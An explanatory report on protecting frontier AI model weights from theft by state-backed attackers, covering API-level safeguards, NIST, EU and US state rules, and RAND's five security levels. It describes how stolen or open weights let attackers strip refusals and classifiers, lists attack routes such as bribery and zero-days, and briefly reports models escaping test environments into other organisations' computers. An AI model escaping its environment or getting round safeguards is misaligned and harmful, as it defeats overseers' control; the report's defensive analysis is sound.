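# Securing Foundation Models Against State-Backed Attackers, and What Follows When API-Only Access Fails

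## What API-only access is and why safety plans depend on it

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad enough data to do many kinds of work, such as writing text and computer code, answering biology questions, and operating other software. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other developers keep their most capable foundation models closed. The model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud partner runs, and people outside use it through an application programming interface (API), which receives requests and returns answers. Chat products work the same way. API-only access is the assumption that nobody outside the developer can use the model except through this controlled interface.

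Developers rely on API-only access to manage misuse, meaning deliberate use of a model to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or the making of a biological weapon. As long as every request passes through the developer's servers, staff can check it, block it and close the account behind it. These controls work only if attackers can't reach the model any other way. The attackers best equipped to bypass the API are state-backed hacking groups, which a government runs, pays or directs.

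### Weights, and what it takes to run them

An attacker would most like to take a model's weights, which are a very long list of numbers. Today's models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units with connections between them, and each weight is the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes training as a process that adjusts these strengths whenever the model makes mistakes. The model's abilities are stored in the weights rather than written by hand, and the weights are files that a computer can copy like any others. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes, about what a portable hard drive holds.

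Whoever copies a model's weights avoids nearly all of the cost of making it, because producing the weights is far more expensive than using them. Pre-training, the first stage of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes the weights, software that does the calculations in the right order, and enough chips to hold the numbers in memory. Serving millions of customers fills data centres, but a single working copy needs perhaps a handful of servers, which a government and many companies and criminal groups could afford.

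### The path of a request

Several layers of checks sit between the user and the model. Companies publish only outlines of these checks, but *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a full set for a hypothetical developer.

The developer first verifies each customer's identity, so that a banned user will struggle to open a new account. An input classifier, a separate AI system trained to recognise harmful requests, then screens each request. If the classifier flags a request, the system rejects it and logs the incident. Otherwise the request goes to the main model, which may answer or refuse. An output classifier then examines the answer together with the request, and blocks and logs anything harmful before it reaches the user.

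The hypothetical developer later reviews users' accumulated requests. It temporarily suspends a user who keeps sending suspicious requests, then warns them, then bans them. In the worst cases, a human reads the log and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer what it should refuse) and retrains the model and its classifiers on new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

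Products differ in the details. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to hand flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them outright as older systems would have. It also began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar set of safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also gives accounts it rates as higher risk a model that refuses a wider range of requests.

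These layers can work well. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first classifiers of this type cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased computing needs by 23.7%. The newer design adds only about 1%. It screens all traffic with a check that uses very little compute, then passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that sees both sides of the conversation. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak (a single trick that works across many requests). But all of these attempts went through Anthropic's own system, so the figures measure how hard it is to get a harmful answer out of a guarded model and don't apply to a copy running somewhere else.

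### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

The protections along this path fall into two groups, which differ in whether they still apply after a theft. Server-side safeguards, such as account checks, classifiers, monitoring and bans, operate outside the model. Built-in safeguards are part of the weights. Developers create them by training the model to refuse harmful requests or by removing dangerous material from the training data.

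The part of a system that a safeguard examines doesn't determine whether the safeguard is server-side. The low-compute first check in Anthropic's newer design is a probe that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Although the probe examines the model's internals, it is still server-side because it is a separate component, and someone with a copy of the weights would not run it.

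A stolen copy of a model keeps its built-in safeguards, but these are weaker than they may appear to an ordinary user. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which still leaves about one request in twelve to the outer layers. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. In Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts at evasion, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. A thief who took the weights without the classifiers would have something much closer to Mythos 5.

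Open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, provide a good deal of evidence about how well safeguards hold up once a developer no longer controls the weights. Closed models, the kind offered through APIs, are at the other end of a range. Some APIs fall in between because they let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that users of open-weight models can remove refusals by fine-tuning, that the developer can neither monitor how the model is used nor force an update, and that release is irreversible. They expect stolen closed weights to pose similar risks, except that the stolen model would probably be more capable.

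Guarding a closed model matters most while the model is new. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so anyone can soon download the abilities of an older model. Guarding an older model may therefore achieve little if judged by marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what attackers can already do with other tools. But dangerous abilities appear first in the newest models, and a lead of several months gives defenders time to fix software or prepare in other ways.

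### How safety plans came to depend on the assumption

Until 2025, developers mostly argued that their models could not give meaningful help with the worst harms. That argument does not depend on API-only access, since a model that cannot help a customer build a weapon cannot help a thief build one either. Then the models improved, and in the summer of 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities, as AI Lab Watch's commentary *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* recounts. The companies could no longer rely on the models' inability to help, so they had to stop extremists both from misusing the models through the API and from acquiring the weights.

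Google DeepMind acknowledges in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that someone with a model's weights may be able to bypass many of the misuse mitigations, and gives this as the reason for security measures to prevent copying of the weights.

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues (a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) makes the dependence explicit. Its central claim is that risk stays below a chosen threshold if the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures. A separate claim is that the safeguards will remain in place and keep working for as long as the model is deployed. Without that claim, the red-team results and risk estimates no longer support the conclusion. The plan for responding to rising risk has the same dependence. The developer gets a month, a figure the paper calls arbitrary, to harden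 the safeguards or restrict access to the model, and neither step affects a copy that someone else is running.

The misuser in the case is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. That focus is reasonable when the concern is someone using a chat interface to help make a biological weapon at home, but it leaves out governments. The two threats can also combine, because a state that steals a model may sell it, publish it or store it carelessly, and the novice could then get a version without safeguards. AI Lab Watch complained that the companies avoid discussing this possibility.

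### Three ways the assumption can fail

API-only access fails most completely when someone copies the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the attacker has already broken into a server that answers users' requests and can read the unencrypted weights there. The attacker must then exfiltrate the weights, which means getting them out of the developer's systems without permission. This is harder than stealing customer records because the files are so large and part of a model is worth far less than the whole. The attacker in this scenario must send everything over the network, whereas an insider in the data centre could use a USB drive.

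Developers have begun to protect the weight files themselves. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights. This is somewhat reassuring, but a competent spy service would be unlikely to disclose a theft.

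An attacker can also bypass the model's access controls without copying the weights, for instance by using stolen login details or going through a poorly protected supplier. How bad this is depends on the kind of access gained, since classifiers still screen an ordinary customer's account but an account meant for trusted testers may have few of them. In either case the model remains on servers that the developer or its partners control, so they can cut off the attacker's access once someone notices the intrusion, which they can never do with copied weights.

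The last route is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities. The technique is normal and cheap. DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to fine-tune its V3 model for a reported $10,000 or so, excluding the cost of pre-training V3. A rival can do the same with a closed model by sending it many questions and training on the replies. The rival needs a decent student model to begin with, and the resulting imitation will probably be worse than the original in many respects. The imitation might also have none of the original's safeguards, which is why Anthropic included distillation among the things Fable 5's classifiers look for.

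The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), distinguishes unauthorized access from unauthorized use. Unauthorized access means breaking the security around a model to get its weights, information that helps to rebuild it, or use of it. For example, someone might find a stranger's API key (the password that a program sends with each request) in code posted online and use it to send requests. Unauthorized use is the misuse of access that the developer did grant, as when a paying subscriber coaxes the model into writing a convincing fake bank email, against the terms of service. Good access controls help against the person with the stolen key but not against the subscriber, for whom the developer needs classifiers and monitoring.

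Distillation doesn't fit neatly into this distinction. A company that collects answers through ordinary paid accounts is abusing access it was entitled to. But a large enough collection of answers is arguably information that helps rebuild the model, which would make collecting it unauthorized access too.

### What sets state-backed attackers apart

Most criminals look for the easiest profitable target. A government that wants a particular model can pay a team to spend years trying to steal it, without needing to make a profit. Security specialists call such groups advanced persistent threats. Their persistence is a large part of the problem, because they can wait for the defender to make a mistake.

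States can also afford zero-days, which are software flaws that the defender does not yet know about and so cannot have patched, however carefully they update. Finding them used to take rare skill, but AI is changing that. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, Astra discovered two zero-days while building an attack, and OpenAI says the model can find and exploit such flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Defenders can use the same ability to find the flaws first, and it is not yet obvious which side gains more.

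An intelligence service can also recruit, bribe or threaten an employee whose job already includes handling the weights, and a firewall is useless against that person. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests limiting how many staff can reach the weights and requiring two people to act together. A state may tamper with chips or software before the developer buys them, or get somebody into the data centre. Bengio and colleagues think that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years, even with a serious effort, and they point out that companies lack the classified intelligence they would need to know what to look for.

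For these reasons, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Security Priorities* that AI companies face threats from states that no company can handle alone. The industry, government and civil society experts they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important priority, ahead of every technical measure. RAND, an American research institute, grades attackers on a five-level scale, with the most capable states at the top.

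A state-backed group does not have to use all its capabilities. If an ordinary account is enough, it can open one, and the classifiers may or may not catch it, as with any other customer. Knowing that attackers are state-backed therefore does little to help a developer work out which safeguards will fail. The developer has to look at the route the attackers took and identify which part of the misuse plan assumed they would have only API access.

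## The NIST draft guidance and the laws on model security

In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute released a second draft of its voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-1, which asked developers to check whether a break-in would undo their plans for managing misuse risk. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency behind many of the technical standards that companies follow. It had published the first draft in July 2024 and received comments from more than 70 experts. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft added long appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse, and gave more prominence to marginal risk.

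In section E.3.2 of the cyber appendix, the institute advises developers to consider whether their security would keep out the cyber misuse actors they have identified, potentially including nation-states, "wherever unauthorized access would subvert key assumptions about misuse risk management". Its example of a key assumption is that an API controls access to the model.

The institute has good reason to raise this under cyber misuse. People who want a model's help breaking into computers may well be able to break into the developer's, so the same group could both steal the model and misuse it. With biological weapons, the thief and the misuser are more likely to be different people.

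However, the wording covers only thieves who are also on the list of possible misusers. It might therefore omit a government that wanted the weights only to help its own AI industry catch up, although that government's copy would also lack server-side safeguards.

### Objective 3, step by step

The third of the draft's seven objectives is to protect the model from unauthorized access. This objective's title ends with "if necessary" because only some models pose enough misuse risk to need careful storage.

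The developer should have written threat profiles before training. Each profile sets out a malicious task, who might attempt it, how they would use the model and how harm would follow. If a criminal gang and a state might use the same ability in different ways, they get separate profiles. The developer then estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, allowing for the tools attackers already have.

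Under Practice 3.1, the developer assesses whether and how much unauthorized access would add to these risks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests considering attackers' motives and sophistication, and how well the developer follows ordinary security standards. The developer should also consider insiders, who may act alone or with outsiders. Where relevant, it can bring in red teams and penetration testers, who attack its systems with permission to find out how hard they are to break into.

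A penetration test can miss a way in that a state would find, because the test might last a few weeks and a state can keep trying for years. The institute accepts that organisations may be unable to match a real attacker's time and resources. For safeguard tests, it suggests compensating by giving the testers extra access or an easier task. A developer could do the same when testing its network, for instance by letting the testers start from an employee's laptop.

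Practice 3.2 covers defences, which should be in proportion to the risk. The institute recommends existing government and industry standards and measures specific to AI, such as protecting against the exfiltration of very large files and against attempts to extract a model through its answers. It also recommends insider controls and reassessing the risk as each defence is added.

The fifth recommendation is the strictest. A developer should build a model that "relies on confidentiality to manage misuse risk" only when it has sufficiently mitigated the risk of unauthorized access. If the developer learns that this risk has increased, it should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control. A model relies on confidentiality if the developer's plan for managing misuse risk works only while outsiders don't have the weights, as with any dangerous model whose safeguards run mostly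 on the developer's servers.

This condition applies to development, whereas companies usually treat the decision to release a model as the moment when safety matters most. The earlier date makes sense for theft because a thief can take a checkpoint months before the product goes on sale. A company that improves its security only after training has already run that risk.

A developer can use Practice 4.2 of the draft to find out how far a model relies on confidentiality. Under this practice, red teams consider every level of access an attacker might have, from the API to the weights, and identify the lowest level at which they can do the harm. If they fail through the API but succeed with the weights, the plan depends on keeping the weights secret.

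### The procedure applied to an invented developer

Suppose a company called Larkspur plans to train a model that will be very good at finding software flaws. One of its threat profiles describes a state-backed group that extorts money from hospitals and manufacturers by breaking into their networks and locking their files. The model could take over the search for a way in, which takes a fifth of the group's working time.

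Larkspur estimates that the group does $400 million of harm a year without the model. Under a simple calculation in the cyber appendix, a group that automates 20% of its work can do the same job in 80% of the time, so it can attempt 25% more attacks (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If harm rises in proportion, the model's marginal risk before any safeguards is $100 million a year. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be this simple. Each additional target may be harder to break into than the last, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers.

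Larkspur's own tests on a similar, older model suggest that classifiers and bans would prevent nine-tenths of the extra harm if the group had to use the API. That leaves a residual risk of $10 million a year. When the testers get the weights instead, they remove the refusals, run the model without classifiers and bring back the full $100 million. If *p* is the chance that the group has stolen the weights, the expected extra harm in a year, in millions of dollars, is

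10 × (1 − *p*) + 100 × *p* = 10 + 90*p*

Larkspur has decided to accept no more than $20 million, so *p* has to stay below about 11%. (The real limit should be lower, since a stolen copy goes on causing harm in later years.)

Next, under Practice 3.1, penetration testers start from an engineer's laptop and reach a server with unencrypted weights in nine days. Sixty employees can open the weight files without asking anyone. The security team puts *p* at 30%, which makes the expected harm $37 million, so Larkspur should not begin training.

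The company then applies Practice 3.2. It cuts the number of employees with access from sixty to twelve, requires two people for each access, encrypts stored copies and caps how much data may leave the servers that hold the weights (an egress limit). After more tests, the team lowers its estimate of *p* to 5%. Expected harm is now $14.5 million, which leaves some margin of safety below the limit. The institute advises such a margin because the estimates are so uncertain. Larkspur begins training.

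Four months later, an intelligence agency warns Larkspur that the same group has broken into the firm that maintains its data centre. The team raises *p* to 25%, expected harm rises to $32.5 million, and the fifth recommendation applies again. Postponing the launch would not help, because the group is after weights that already exist. Larkspur could pause training so that the weights don't become more useful, move its checkpoints offline, and cut off the maintenance firm's access. It could also retrain from scratch without the data that made the model so good at hacking, which would reduce the $100 million but would not change *p*.

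### What the draft leaves open

Larkspur itself supplied the numbers that decided its case, including the $20 million limit. The draft sets no such limit, because the U.S. AI Safety Institute leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk. It also gives no number or test for "sufficiently mitigated". A competitor with a $40 million limit could have started training immediately, with sixty people able to open the files, and still said it had followed the guidance.

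The institute also doesn't require developers to defend against any particular grade of attacker. It treats states as one possible attacker for developers to consider. A note refers readers to RAND's work on securing model weights for help in judging attackers' sophistication, but developers don't have to reach any level on RAND's five-level security scale.

The draft has no enforcement mechanism either. A developer that follows it writes one summary of its tests and another of its security measures, can reserve the sensitive details for national security authorities, and doesn't need anyone to approve the result. Guidance this flexible will mostly restrain companies that already wanted to be careful, although a fixed threshold would have been hard to defend in early 2025 because nobody could reliably estimate *p*.

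Some commenters wanted the guidance to be more flexible still. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, objected that the first draft treated all dual-use models as alike. It also asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. The second draft moves in this direction, with a note that the state of the science may put some objectives out of reach and that the practices may then mainly help a developer get closer to them. This is a large concession for weight security, because a developer may get closer to adequate protection and still leave a state able to steal the weights.

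In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation requested an incident-reporting mechanism to track misuse after deployment. NIST's second draft recommends that developers share verified reports of misuse with incident databases and with each other. Such reports would be much harder to gather about a stolen copy of a model.

In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed the expanded guidance for other companies in the supply chain. That guidance is directly relevant to theft because cloud providers often run the servers that store model weights. Under the draft, cloud providers can protect the weights physically and digitally, and work with developers to match the protection to the risk.

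The institute released the draft on 15 January 2025, partly on the basis of President Biden's 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI. President Trump revoked the order five days later, and the draft lost its political support. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft's current status is unclear. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still called it an active initiative, but only as of August 2025.

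### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble mentions leaks, unauthorised access and theft, but neither the preamble nor the article specifies what level of security would be adequate against which attackers.

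Most of the detail is in a July 2025 code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents the code as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duty and must demonstrate compliance by other means. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with theft. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

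The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the main security commitment. Signatories must protect a model throughout its life, until they publish or securely delete its weights, so that the risks from theft and unauthorised access are acceptable. The commitment exempts any model less capable than one that anybody can already download, which is a simple form of marginal-risk reasoning.

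Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". The code doesn't name state-backed attackers here. A leading developer would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect them, particularly if it has warned about them in public. But the company makes that judgement, and the regulator can only question it afterwards.

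The code is much more concrete about defences than the NIST draft. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt the files in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. They check at least every six months who and what may have access, run background checks on staff who could reach the weights, and limit how fast data can leave through internal interfaces. Where appropriate, they should also use confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a chip is processing it. A company may phase these measures in as its models become more capable, and may replace any of them with another that achieves the same objective.

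The code also has a rule similar to NIST's on confidentiality. If the risks from a model are not acceptable, the signatory may not go ahead with developing, selling or using it until it has improved its defences and assessed the risks again. In judging what is acceptable, it must leave a margin for attackers getting around its security. Before putting the model on the market, it must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Theft of the weights is an obvious example for a closed model with dangerous abilities, so an honest description, which a regulator would read, would cover much the same ground as E.3.2.

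That regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The company normally sends it the report by the day the model goes on the market. The report covers the Security Goal, the defences and why the company thinks they meet the goal, including how they compare with relevant standards or guidance. The code gives RAND's report on model weights as an example of such guidance but doesn't set a required level. The public gets a summary at most, without the sensitive parts. If attackers exfiltrate the weights, the company must send the AI Office a first account within five days of learning of the breach.

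The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can demand information, get access to models and order recalls. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code calls for independent security reviews where a company's own expertise falls short, so a developer with a large security team could do much of the checking itself. The AI Office doesn't have to accept the outcome, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

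### California and New York

California relies much more on public disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties".

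That phrase covers both insiders and outsiders but doesn't specify how capable they are. A company could write that it defends against criminals, make no promise about foreign intelligence services, and might well satisfy the law. If it put this that plainly, readers would at least know what it had and hadn't promised. The company may redact details to protect its cybersecurity, which is reasonable but makes vagueness easier to excuse.

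No state official approves the framework in advance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published framework. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by promising more in its framework.

SB 53 is weakest on thefts that have already happened. Exfiltration of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers then have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger to life. If a state copied the weights and used them quietly for espionage, the developer would not have to report it under SB 53, whereas the European code would require a report of the exfiltration itself.

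The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further on attackers. It called for protections against unauthorized access leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". That wording is still vague, but a company would have struggled to read it as excluding states. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. When it takes effect, which is due to happen on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

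A developer can probably meet much of this with one set of documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document from a research group that evaluates AI systems, draws mainly on the European code and secondarily on other sources, including SB 53. Companies that sell in both Europe and the United States will have to meet the European requirements anyway, so the code is likely to matter most in practice, even for American developers.

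### The White House Accord

The nearest thing to a common commitment at the federal level is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary.

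The two-page accord has four layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

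None of the four layers in Mascellino's account mentions the theft of weights. The accord followed incidents in which models got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, and its terms on hacking are meant to prevent more of them. Some of the same controls would also help against thieves. A limit on outgoing traffic, for example, makes it harder for a model to reach the internet and for a spy to copy the model. But a company could meet the accord's terms on hacking by its models without considering whether a foreign intelligence service could steal one.

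The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The outside auditors could still be useful, since neither California's law nor the NIST draft requires them. Whether they examine weight security will depend on what the companies ask them to review.

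## RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights

Both the NIST draft and the European code cite *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five colleagues wrote for RAND (2024). At the time, companies were promising to secure each model in proportion to its danger, but they had no shared way to tell which defences would stop which attackers. RAND graded attacks by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defences by security level (SL1 to SL5). A system at SL3 should stop most attacks at OC3 and below.

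### Five grades of attacker

An OC grade describes a single operation, not a group or a country. A capable hacking group on a low-priority job may work at OC2, and one government can run operations at both OC4 and OC5. RAND defines each grade by the people, time and money behind the operation, and by what the attackers already have when it starts.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Head start | Typical attackers |
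|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
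| OC4 | 100, including spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

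According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a leading AI company could easily be among the targets. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation, but there are only a handful of them.

Insiders fit awkwardly into OC3. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped the two because stopping either requires about the same investment from a company, although the measures only partly overlap.

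### The 38 attack vectors

RAND sorts 38 attack vectors (techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights) into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing login details, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to hard-to-reach data or networks, physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which targets people instead of machines.

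Some attacks need little skill. An attacker may find a second copy of the weights that a researcher left on a poorly guarded server. Other attacks start with a supplier, as when thieves got into the network of the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning system and exposed the financial data of 110 million customers. In a side-channel attack, a spy picks up signals that a machine gives off by accident, such as changes in its power use. This is probably too slow for collecting terabytes of weights, but it could reveal the short key that decrypts them. A state can also train someone for years and get them hired, which RAND calls candidate placement.

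Experts then scored how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. These are seven of the 38 rows:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
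| Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Across the whole table, OC5 attackers get the top score on 20 vectors, OC4 attackers on nine and OC3 attackers on two. Amateurs never score above 3.

Each score estimates the chance that the most capable attacker in a grade would succeed against a hypothetical average technology company with SL1 defences, which a leading AI developer should exceed. "Success" means that the attack gets the attacker nearer to the weights, and a full theft may take several such steps. The 4 for bribery at OC3 therefore does not mean that a criminal gang has a 60–80% chance of buying a frontier model's weights.

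### Why each level needs more than the last

RAND used the scores to place each defence in the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on the attack vector it addresses. Side-channel attacks first score above 1 at OC4, for example, so defences against them begin at SL4. The experts then adjusted the resulting lists over several rounds. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 should also have everything from the three levels below.

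SL1 is roughly the security a company gets by using modern cloud services sensibly. The company restricts and logs access to the weights, requires staff to use a second proof of identity as well as a password, and installs software updates within about two weeks. This stops hobbyists and attackers who try the same trick on thousands of companies. A professional who spends weeks on one company will probably find a weakness it overlooked.

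SL2 therefore mostly means applying standard security measures everywhere. The company keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them with well-protected keys, hires outsiders to test its defences, and has qualified people on call day and night.

These measures may fail against someone who works at the company or has a zero-day. At SL3, the security team assumes that attackers already have some undetected access, and reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. It also builds two independent layers of defence and tests each as though the other had failed. The team should have at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger.

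A state may have many zero-days at once, enough to get through two layers of software, so SL4 calls for four layers and moves the most important protections into hardware. Cables with limited bandwidth cap the data leaving the protected machines, and confidential computing protects the weights while chips are using them. SL4 also calls for a security team of about 100 people that can veto product decisions, with at least ten members who have direct experience of capable state hackers. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these requirements.

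RAND's text gives eight attack vectors that are within reach of OC4 and OC5 but not OC1 to OC3, though its table shows nine. They include armed break-ins, placing job candidates at a company and using an investment to put pressure on it. Few companies have reason to plan for these until they expect a state to attack them.

SL5 has eight layers and keeps the weights either on a network with no outside connection or in special devices that can run the model but can't release them. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart its attackers, a more cautious wording than the "can likely thwart" it uses for the lower levels.

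### One bribed engineer at each level

A research engineer who agrees to hand over a model's weights for money may not know who is paying. RAND points out that a spy can pose as anyone, including a campaigner for more open AI, or disguise the bribe as a fee for trying a new product.

At SL1, the engineer can probably copy the files. The company gives access only to relevant groups of employees but trusts them to keep sensitive material on company devices. It logs which account opened the weights and when, which may help investigators after a theft.

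At SL2, the weights are no longer on anyone's laptop, the engineer needs a physical security key to open them, and nobody can edit the log. But the whole development team may still have access, and the key doesn't stop an engineer who is authorized to use it. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2 and says they are among the biggest risks that remain at this level.

SL3 is the first level at which the engineer can't read the files directly. Staff can use approved functions that return only the model's outputs, run their own code in a system that releases very little data, or work freely in a sealed room without network connections or storage devices. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code, 50 use the sealed room and 20 copy the files. It gives one gigabyte a month as a possible limit for each researcher. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years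 to extract a terabyte. The engineer could try to weaken the code that enforces the limit, but a second employee would have to approve the change.

If a second employee must approve an engineer's code changes, a state can bribe the engineer and hack the second employee's computer. At SL4, the company therefore makes such changes wait at least 24 hours, where other staff can see them, and relies on hardware limits that no code change can lift. Even two people together can't reach the machines without further approval. The company also monitors employees with direct access, much as the U.S. military's Personnel Reliability Program monitors people who handle nuclear weapons.

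At SL5 nobody works with the system alone, and employees with access get physical protection, which makes them harder to threaten. An engineer willing to help an attacker might still have no way to get the weights out of the building. But no isolation is perfect. One expert told RAND that classified networks with no intended internet connection had about 300 unintended communications a year.

### What the estimates rest on

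RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials. It showed them draft scores, took their corrections, and held workshops to debate the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The final scores are a rough "center of mass" of these opinions, except where a claim contradicted known cases.

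RAND also relied mainly on those cases to decide which vectors to list. It looked for a successful real-world attack, and otherwise relied on experts who judged the vector likely or knew of secret examples. The cases show that the techniques work against banks, governments, nuclear facilities and software companies, but they are much weaker evidence about AI developers. In 2024 RAND could point to only one leak of a leading model, or arguably two, which is far too few to check the scores against.

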